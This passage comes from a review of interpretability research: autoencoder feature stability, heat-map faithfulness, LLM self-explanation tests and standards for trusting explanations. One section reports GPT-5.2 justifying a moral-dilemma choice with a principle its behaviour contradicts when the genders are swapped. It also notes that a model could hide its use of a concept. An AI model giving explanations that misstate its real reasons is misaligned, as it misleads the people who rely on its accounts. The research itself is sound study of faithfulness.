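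Features that appeared in both autoencoders had better descriptions on average. Both had a feature for the percent sign, for example, with description scores of 0.95 and 0.97. But a feature that appeared in only one autoencoder could also have a good description. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865. Its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. A list of the model's features taken from a single autoencoder would include many accurately described features that the next run would not reproduce, and would miss others.

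In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured recurrence more precisely by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and compared only decoder directions.

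Stable features had better descriptions. When a language model used a feature's description to judge whether each of 14 passages activated the feature, perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common for stable features as for unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features also used the word "substring" more often (38.9%, compared with 11.3% for stable features) and "phrase" less often (4.1%, compared with 32.0%). GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

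Instability may not be the direct cause of the lower scores. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and a language model may be worse at spotting fragments of spelling than phrases. In a further experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, built a new autoencoder from those most likely to recur, and trained it briefly. Its mean description score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for a standard autoencoder, and its reconstruction was about as good. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that researchers can select better-described features by retraining and keeping the features that recur.

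Repeatability also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which description scores had failed to do. Gerasimov and colleagues found few stable features in a GPT-2 with random weights, although the descriptions could still score highly. In the trained model, removing stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

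An unstable feature is not necessarily noise, however. Suppose one run finds three perpendicular directions, and another finds a direction halfway between all three. The cosine similarity between the new direction and each of the old ones is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt 3} \approx 0.58$$

so it fails the 0.7 threshold, although the first run's three features can express it exactly. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. Individual unstable features rarely returned, but the space they occupied together was similar from run to run. In artificial data where 20 features shared a two-dimensional space, those features recurred only about 25% of the time, while unrelated features nearly always did. In such cases each run's descriptions may be accurate, but none of them is the only correct way to divide the space.

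A better autoencoder does not always have more repeatable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of features active at once from 32 to 80, the explained variance rose from 0.862 to 0.902, but the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50%. Allowing more active features gives the autoencoder more ways to reach the same reconstruction. More training data made features more repeatable up to a point, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

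Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the reconstruction, repeatability and descriptions of autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with those of reference versions trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with little data. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Description scores did not consistently improve with more data, and in several settings they were higher with less.

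Ghosh and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the training data. Random selection gave better reconstruction, but selecting activations that were as different as possible from one another gave better description scores in 79% of comparisons. An autoencoder can therefore become easier to describe while becoming a worse model of the layer. They also prove that two runs will converge on the same features as data increase, but only if there is a single best set of features and training comes close to finding it. The overlapping spaces in GPT-2 suggest that there is often no single best set.

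### Heat maps from 30,000 image classifiers

Random networks are an extreme case, and most people who want an explanation are choosing between working models of different quality. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023) studied such models using 30,000 small image classifiers. All had the same three-layer architecture with 4,970 parameters, but they differed in training settings, such as the optimiser and initialisation method, which the makers of the collection had drawn at random. The explanations were heat maps showing how much each part of a picture contributed to the classification.

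For each picture, Karimi and colleagues estimated how much each setting changed the networks' predictions and how much it changed the heat maps. They reasoned that if a heat map explains the prediction, the settings that strongly affect one should also strongly affect the other. They correlated the two effects within eight bands of accuracy, from the worst fifth of the networks to the best 1%. Their ideal was an "explanation" that simply repeats the prediction, which gives a perfect correlation.

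The correlation was higher in the more accurate bands for two of the four heat-map methods, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, but it was never more than moderate and fell again in the top 1%. This is some evidence that explanations of better models reflect their predictions more closely. The best networks make very similar predictions, which leaves little variation to correlate and may explain the fall in the top 1%.

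A second analysis was less encouraging. A training setting can affect a heat map directly or by changing the prediction. To separate these effects, Karimi and colleagues shuffled the predictions between networks, recomputed the heat maps for the shuffled predictions, and measured how far the correlation fell. A large fall means that much of the setting's effect passed through the prediction. All four methods fell short of the ideal, and the shortfall grew with the networks' accuracy. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the other two methods, most of the effect bypassed the prediction.

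The two results are compatible, since a method can improve while the gap between it and the ideal widens. But the ideal is a questionable standard for faithfulness. Two networks can reach the same prediction by different means, and their explanations should then differ, as Rawal and colleagues argued. Karimi and colleagues' measure would count that difference as a fault. Accurate networks agree on most pictures, so this could happen on many of them. The widening gap shows that the prediction determines less of the heat map than many readers assume, but not how much of the rest is error and how much accurately reflects differences between the networks.

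### Models that explain themselves

A large language model can describe its own reasons, and a user can check the description by changing the question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made this into a test of faithfulness. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the observer, then sees a similar question and predicts how the first model will answer it, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

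$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A negative value means that the explanation misleads the observer.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two questions in a pair described real cases that differed in at most two respects, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Five other language models served as observers. For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the observers' average accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, a gain of 36%. All 18 models had a positive gain overall:

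| Family | Normalised gain, from the smallest or cheapest model tested to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) | 11%, 16%, 24%, 29%, 34%, 36% |
| Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) | 18%, 37%, 34%, 35% |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, 5.2) | 33%, 34%, 35% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 27%, 34%, 28% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 31%, 28% |

Greater capability makes explanations more faithful at first, then stops helping. Gemma 3 4B has the highest gain, though it is far less capable than the proprietary models, and Claude Opus did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet. Letting models reason for longer helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly and did not help GPT-5.2. The share of seriously misleading explanations, which led all five observers to the wrong prediction, fell from about 15% for the smallest Qwen model to between 6% and 9% for the proprietary models that Mayne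 and colleagues list, but there was no steady decline among those proprietary models.

GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation when it had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on moral dilemmas was −30%, so observers would have done better to ignore its explanations.

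The most important control replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The difference was significant in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But 88% to 95% of the gain remained, so most of what the observers learned could have come from any capable model that explained the same answer. Most of the gain is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge, although the original explanations may still be faithful, because different models may rely on the same evidence.

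Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the observers. Without an explanation, they too often expected the answer to change when it did not, and explanations roughly halved that error for the three weaker observers. The two strongest observers had a normalised gain of about 23 to 24%, compared with 33 to 36% for the others, based on the average accuracies that Mayne and colleagues report. However, the strongest two made fewer predictions. A model's measured faithfulness therefore depends partly on which observer reads its explanations.

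Other researchers have reached less favourable conclusions. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) summarises recent work as finding that self-explanations are often unfaithful. Many earlier tests plant a misleading cue in the question and check whether the model reports using it. Mayne and colleagues object that newer models follow such cues less often, so these tests have less to detect. They also cite Matton and colleagues (2025), who changed one concept in a question at a time and found that faithfulness fell as models got larger. When Mayne and colleagues applied this method to breast-cancer cases, it produced medically inconsistent patients. This objection weakens the negative result, but a model that conceals its use of one concept could still score well on average over thousands of ordinary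 cases. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger trend with size, in the opposite direction. A model classifies a text, edits it as little as possible to change its own answer, and then classifies the edited text. Faithfulness is the share of edits that do change the answer. Across ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, size correlated with faithfulness at 0.87, and faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

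That rate can't continue for long, because going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which would add more than 70 points, and the share cannot exceed 100%. A steep rise among small models is therefore compatible with the plateau that Mayne and colleagues found. A model can also score well on this measure by being good at the task. For example, a capable model can turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one and classify both correctly without knowing anything about how it classifies reviews. Having another model write the edits, as Mayne and colleagues did with explanations, would help separate self-knowledge from good writing.

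Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to identify the key evidence before making their edits. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words people marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. A reader who judged these explanations by how sensible they looked would therefore have preferred the less faithful ones.

Models can also be trained directly to give more faithful explanations. Doi and colleagues used a feature-attribution method to construct one-word explanations that were likely to be faithful, then trained language models to produce them. The improvement carried over between three styles of explanation, which suggests that the models learned more than a format. But the attribution method determined which explanations counted as faithful, so the training could have included any errors it made about the model.

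## Proposed standards for trusting an explanation

An explanation can come from an accurate model, match the explanations of other models, describe that model well, and still be wrong about the world. Several groups have therefore proposed conditions that an explanation, or the method that produced it, should meet before anyone relies on it. Some test the explanation against the world, and others test it only against the model.

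### Screening followed by a new experiment

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a scheme called TRUST, which extends the two frameworks that Yu helped to write. It grades a method of explanation on five tiers, each meant to demand stronger independent evidence than the one before:

| Tier | What the method has to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | The model predicts well, including for important subgroups, and the explanation matches the model and is useful to a stated group of people |
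| 2. Expert grounding | Independent experts can check the explanations efficiently, ideally without knowing which are real and which are controls |
| 3. Shared meaning | Similar inputs give similar explanations, and people in different fields read them the same way |
| 4. Transfer | The method works on dozens of datasets and recovers the right answer where somebody knows it |
| 5. New evidence | An explanation leads to a new experiment or intervention, and the result confirms it |

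Their main example is the iterative random forest, which looks for features that act in combination. It grows an ordinary random forest, ranks the features by importance, grows another forest that favours the high-ranked ones, and repeats. Two features on the same path through a tree count as a candidate interaction. The method then resamples the data many times and keeps only the combinations that recur, so it uses both prediction and stability to narrow the candidates before anyone does an experiment.

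In one application, the forest predicted which stretches of DNA switch genes on in fruit fly embryos. Published experiments supported 16 of its 20 highest-ranked pairs of interacting factors. In another, a variant of the method searched for the genetic causes of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Biologists reviewed its candidates alongside mid-ranked and random ones, without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions it suggested.

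These are good results from small samples. The exact 95% confidence interval is 56% to 94% for 16 successes out of 20, and 28% to 99% for four out of five. The fly result also fits the fifth tier poorly, because the experiments were already in the literature. It fits better in the second tier, for which Sanchez and Yu also cite it. Neither success rate has a baseline. Biologists study some fly proteins so heavily that even random pairs might often have published support. The heart study had suitable controls for its expert review, but Sanchez and Yu report no laboratory tests of those controls. As in the fMRI experiment, we know how often the explanations that passed screening succeeded, but not how often the rejected ones would have.

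Sanchez and Yu graded three other methods more briefly. Generative causal testing is the method behind the fMRI experiment. CD-T finds the internal parts of a language model that matter for an output, and SPEX finds combinations of words that together affect an output.

| Tier | Iterative random forest | Generative causal testing | CD-T | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
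| 2. Expert grounding | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Shared meaning | Robust | Partial | Partial | Not addressed |
| 4. Transfer | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. New evidence | Robust | Robust | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Generative causal testing is robust on the fifth tier because the method includes a scanner test. It is only partial on the first tier because the language model that writes the phrase may oversimplify or invent something. On the second tier, its phrases matched the known functions of some brain regions, but no experts reviewed them blind. Sanchez and Yu give no separate reason for the partial grade on the third tier. On the fourth, Antonello and colleagues had not tried the method on a wide variety of datasets. Sanchez and Yu add that its success rates in the scanner were generally lower than the forest's 80%. That depends on what counts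 as a success, since 41 of the 51 voxels, also 80%, had positive driving scores. The figure falls to about 60% after allowing for positive scores that arise by chance.

Yu co-authored all four methods, and the scheme grew out of the work on iterative random forests. The high marks for iterative random forests are therefore weak evidence that they are the best of the four, or that the scheme identifies good methods. Sanchez and Yu marked their own methods down in many places, but they set no thresholds for "partial" and "robust", so another grader could grade the same facts differently.

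The case for requiring a new experiment doesn't depend on the grades, because an experiment can expose an error that every model learned from the same records, and retraining can't. Requiring one also fits Wang and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP and LIME should be used to suggest hypotheses, not confirm them. But some experiments are impossible, such as testing whether asthma protects pneumonia patients by withholding the extra care that those with asthma normally receive. The scheme also grades methods, while a reader usually wants to know about one explanation. "Food preparation" and "surprise" came from the same method and had the same grades, but only one of them raised its voxel's response.

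### Controls for a concept's usual companions

Even a successful experiment may not identify the cause. The voxel that responded to text about birthdays, for example, may respond to any social gathering. *From Activation to Causality* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) would require controls that separate a concept from whatever usually accompanies it. Its method, BrainCause, looks for parts of the brain that respond to a visual concept such as surfing.

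An image generator first makes 300 pictures of the concept. A language model then proposes ten related concepts that can appear without it, such as a beach, a wave or a man fishing, and the generator makes pictures of those. For some of the original pictures, an editing model makes up to ten altered versions that remove or replace the concept and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Another model checks that the concept is absent from the related pictures and the edited ones. Finally, an encoding model predicts how each voxel would respond to every picture.

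Let $a(x)$ be the response to picture $x$, measured in standard deviations. With $n$ pictures $x_i$ of the concept and edited versions $x_i^{(k)}$, BrainCause computes

$$S_{\text{neg}} = \frac1n\sum_i a(x_i) - \bar a_{\text{top 10}}, \qquad S_{\text{edit}} = \frac1n\sum_i\Big[a(x_i) - \max_k a\big(x_i^{(k)}\big)\Big]$$

where $\bar a_{\text{top 10}}$ is the average response to the ten look-alikes that produce the strongest responses. The specificity score is the mean of $S_{\text{neg}}$ and $S_{\text{edit}}$. A voxel that responds to water would respond almost as strongly after the editing model removed the surfer, so its score would be low.

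Golbari and colleagues tested this on 260 concepts, using scans of people who had each looked at about 10,000 photographs. They compared BrainCause with MindSimulator, an earlier method that picks the voxels with the highest predicted response to a concept. In the first participant, 73.4% of the regions that MindSimulator found (about 190), including the one for surfing, had a negative specificity score on new pictures. Golbari and colleagues call these false positives. BrainCause instead ranks voxels by specificity and reports no region for concepts that scored badly in training. It reduced false positives to 23% and raised true positives from 26.6% to 38.7%. Its two figures add up to only 62%, apparently because the unreported concepts make up the rest. If so, about 37% of the regions that BrainCause reported were still false positives.

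"False positive" is a harsh label for a negative $S_{\text{neg}}$, because a negative score doesn't mean that the concept is irrelevant to the region. If a region's responses to 100 look-alikes follow a normal distribution, the ten strongest will average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean of all 100. The region could then respond to the concept one standard deviation more strongly than to the typical look-alike and still have a negative score.

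More importantly, these counts come from predicted responses. Nobody has scanned people looking at the edited pictures, or at any of the generated ones. The only measured responses are to photographs that people had already seen in the scanner, some of which show a target concept or one of its look-alikes. An appendix compares different ways of choosing a region, averaged over four people and the 50 concepts on which each way did best:

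| Basis for choosing the region | Look-alikes, predicted | Look-alikes, measured | Edits, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted response to the concept (MindSimulator) | −0.44 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Generated look-alikes only | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Edits only | 0.45 | 0.21 | 1.42 |
| Measured look-alikes only | −0.10 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| BrainCause's full combination | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

Each control works well on its own kind of test but carries over poorly between predicted and measured responses. Regions chosen with the edits alone were slightly less specific in real brains than MindSimulator's (0.21 against 0.27), and regions chosen with the generated look-alikes alone were even less specific. The full combination does well on real responses largely because it includes measured look-alikes. Without them, its score falls from 0.71 to 0.45. MindSimulator's regions, which fail on predicted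 look-alikes, have a positive score on measured ones. The measured test may be easier, since the dataset has few suitable photographs for many concepts and so fewer chances of a very strong look-alike. Even so, the claim that most activation-based findings are false applies so far only to the encoding model.

The significance tests show the same gap. They test whether a region's score for its own concept is higher than its scores for unrelated concepts. Of 260 combinations of a concept and a person, 173 passed for generated look-alikes and 101 for edits, but only 47 for measured look-alikes. About 13 would pass by chance. Golbari and colleagues treat many of the combinations that did not pass as undecided, because the photographs needed to test them are missing.

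A revised version of the paper renames the method BrainTRACE and replaces "causal" with "counterfactual specificity", although Golbari and colleagues' project page still uses the causal wording. The new term is more accurate, because giving an encoding model a picture and an edited version of it tests only the model. Showing both versions to a person in a scanner would be a causal test of the brain.

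The control pictures can also be faulty. Some of the supposed look-alikes for "sky" still contained large areas of sky, so the region may have failed because the control was faulty. A control also rules out only the alternative it was made for. Golbari and colleagues accept that a region may be specific only relative to the alternatives their language model proposed.

Still, BrainCause would make a scanner experiment much more informative. Preparing about 1,000 pictures for a concept takes about two hours on one graphics processor, and the method already suggests which ones to show people next. Antonello and colleagues took the equivalent step with text by writing about place names without directions, and they did scan people reading it.

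### Explanations fixed before training

A developer can build a model so that its predictions have to pass through named concepts, instead of testing a description after training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Before training, they compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, each with a label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. They then trained a second model to mark where each concept occurs in over a trillion tokens of text.

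A concept module sits between the main network and the output. The score $\ell_y$ that the model gives to a possible word $y$ is a sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,K_i^{\top}W_y + \sum_j u_j\,U_j^{\top}W_y + \varepsilon^{\top}W_y$$

The first sum covers the known concepts from the library. Concept $i$ has activity $k_i$ and direction $K_i$, and $W_y$ holds the output weights for the word. The second sum covers unknown concepts, which the model forms on its own during training, and the last term is whatever neither kind captures. Because the score equals this sum, setting $k_i$ to zero at this point changes $\ell_y$ by exactly the contribution the explanation gives for concept $i$.

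The design also addresses a weakness of SHAP, which can feed a model combinations of inputs that were absent from its training data. Steerling-8B was trained throughout on text with hidden words, so hiding a word to measure its effect gives the model an ordinary input.

As Madsen and colleagues make clear, the guarantee is narrower than a claim that the model is interpretable. It covers how concepts produce the output, but not how the main network determines which concepts are active. It also doesn't ensure that the concepts' labels are accurate. A concept labeled "sports" might also carry information about gender, which would make the label incomplete even if the concept's calculated contribution were exactly right. In the finished model, about 88% of the size of a typical prediction passes through the concept module, but that figure includes the unknown concepts, which have no label from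 the library. Another language model rated how well the known concepts' directions matched their labels, with an average score of 3.77 out of 5.

How much the module reduces performance is hard to isolate. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size, but those models had 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, which must account for some of the shortfall. Direct comparisons, with and without the module, used smaller models. Over a roughly thousandfold range of computing power $C$, the best achievable loss fell as $C^{-0.060}$ for ordinary next-word models and $C^{-0.070}$ for those with the module. A thousandfold increase would therefore cut the loss by 34% without the module and 38% with it, so the penalty shows no sign of growing with computing power. Madsen and colleagues caution that the steeper curve probably reflects a handicap in the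 smallest models, where the concept library takes up most of the parameters (89% at the smallest size, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B). Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that their best fit to the small models predicted.

Their measures of interpretability also improved with computing power, but which ones improved most depended on how it was used. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and at keeping known and unknown ones separate, while more training text mainly improved the match between a concept and its words.

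Two training runs would still produce different parameters. They would share the library, the treatment of hidden words and the rule for adding up contributions, but the contributions themselves could differ. In the example of the identical thermometers, all three models were simple sums of the same two named inputs, fixed in advance, and they still gave different explanations. Two runs of a language model could likewise predict equally well but divide the credit between "cooking" and "recipes" differently, and their unknown concepts could differ completely.

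This standard therefore nearly guarantees one part of descriptive accuracy but does not improve explanatory accuracy. It is most useful to someone who needs to know what a particular model did, but it does not help with a model that is already trained. The closest equivalent in brain research is the encoding model built on 35 yes-or-no questions, which predicted responses better than the opaque models did. Its questions were also fixed in advance, and its weights still needed testing in the scanner.

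### Keeping a set of explanations

If many models predict equally well, choosing one explanation hides the others. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a "Rashomon explanation", a set of explanations that are all close to the truth and lead to near-optimal predictions.

Li argues against a single explanation on the grounds that anything simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Suppose that predictions based on the explanation have an average loss $\delta$ higher than the true model's on some group of cases, but the two do about equally well overall. If a fraction $\lambda$ of future cases comes from that group, and the rest resemble the training data, the explanation's overall disadvantage grows to at least about $\lambda\delta$. A modest change in who applies for loans could therefore reveal an error that didn't show up in held-out data.

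Li builds the set by using a language model in three roles. In the first, it writes rules from labelled examples, with a random fifth of the features hidden. In the second, it predicts new cases from those rules, and in the third, it looks at the errors and rewrites the rules. Li repeats the process from different starting prompts to produce a collection of explanations. A summary step breaks them into separate claims, such as "a high balance raises the risk of leaving when the customer is new", and keeps each claim that appears in more than half of the explanations.

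Li tested the method on credit scores simulated with a known formula, which gives the true ranking of the four features for each case. The method's rankings had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true rankings, compared with 0.71 for SHAP applied to other models. The formula added independent features without noise, so the test left out correlated features, which did the most harm in Wang and colleagues' simulations. On real data about bank customers, the method was 92.1% accurate at predicting who would leave, compared with 90.3% for the same language model without explanations.

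The evidence is weaker that a set of explanations is better than a single one. Accuracy on the bank data was 91.8% with ten explanations, 92.1% with 50, and 92.0% with 200. The comparison starts at ten, so it doesn't show how much the first few explanations add.

The theory depends on an assumption that goes to the centre of the dispute about prediction. Li proves that, under certain conditions, a more truthful explanation leads to better predictions. To conclude that good predictions identify truthful explanations, Li has to assume the converse:

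$$L(f_E) - L(f^*) \ge \psi\big(d(E, E_S)\big)$$

Here $f_E$ is the model guided by explanation $E$, $f^*$ is the best model, $L$ is expected loss, $d(E, E_S)$ is the distance between $E$ and the true explanation, and $\psi$ is zero at zero and increases with distance. The assumption is that a badly wrong explanation can't produce a near-optimal model, but this fails for the thermometers. If only the first one affects the outcome, an explanation that names only the second is wrong but still gives perfect predictions, so the left side is zero and the right side is positive. Li makes no causal claims for the method, and naming the second thermometer isn't a mistake if the goal is only to identify which measurements carry information.

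The majority vote also creates a problem with such features. If half of the explanations credit one thermometer and half credit the other, neither claim has a majority, and the summary would omit temperature. An error from the records would easily pass the vote, because every explanation would repeat it. Publishing the whole set of explanations avoids the omission but makes the result harder to refute, because a set that includes both "food preparation" and "skilled work with the hands" is consistent with either result of a scanner test.

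So a set is more useful as a list of things to test than as a conclusion. When Antonello and colleagues tested phrases from two encoding models of the same voxel, usually only one of the two worked.

### Using disagreement to test the explainer

Researchers can also use differences within a Rashomon set to test whether SHAP or LIME works correctly. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) use a software-testing technique designed for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes as it should.

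They trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and 85 to predict wine quality. They kept those with a squared error within 15% of the best, which left 16 and 27 models, and applied SHAP and LIME to 50 test cases. The table gives the rate at which each explainer broke five expected relations:

| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
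| Changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| Changing a feature with a score near zero has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
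| The top two features' effects are in the same ratio as their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third row is the most relevant to the Rashomon effect. Its relation has two halves, one for each model. If each half had an independent 50% chance of holding, the relation would fail 75% of the time, which is close to what happened. So when two good models had different explanations, the difference seldom matched a difference in how they behaved. The same three researchers had worked on the traffic study, where SHAP's rankings agreed poorly between models. Some of that disagreement may have come from SHAP rather than from the models.

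However, SHAP gave two models different top features in only 10 to 12% of comparisons, and LIME did so in 3% or fewer. On the wine data, LIME ranked the same feature first for practically every model and test case. Spieker and colleagues can't tell whether that feature dominates or whether LIME fails to show differences between the models. They also warn that a broken relation doesn't always mean the explainer is bad.

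A correct explanation can fail the test, as a linear model shows. SHAP gives feature $j$ the score $w_j(x_j - \bar x_j)$, its weight times its difference from the average, while raising the feature by $\delta$ changes the prediction by $w_j\delta$. Suppose two features have weights 3 and 1 and are 0.1 and 2 above their averages. Their SHAP scores are 0.3 and 2, so the second ranks higher, but changing the first moves the prediction three times as far as changing the second by the same amount. SHAP measures how far a feature has moved this prediction from the average, while the test measures how sensitive the prediction is to a further change. LIME estimates something closer to sensitivity, which may be why it did as well as SHAP or better in nearly every row.
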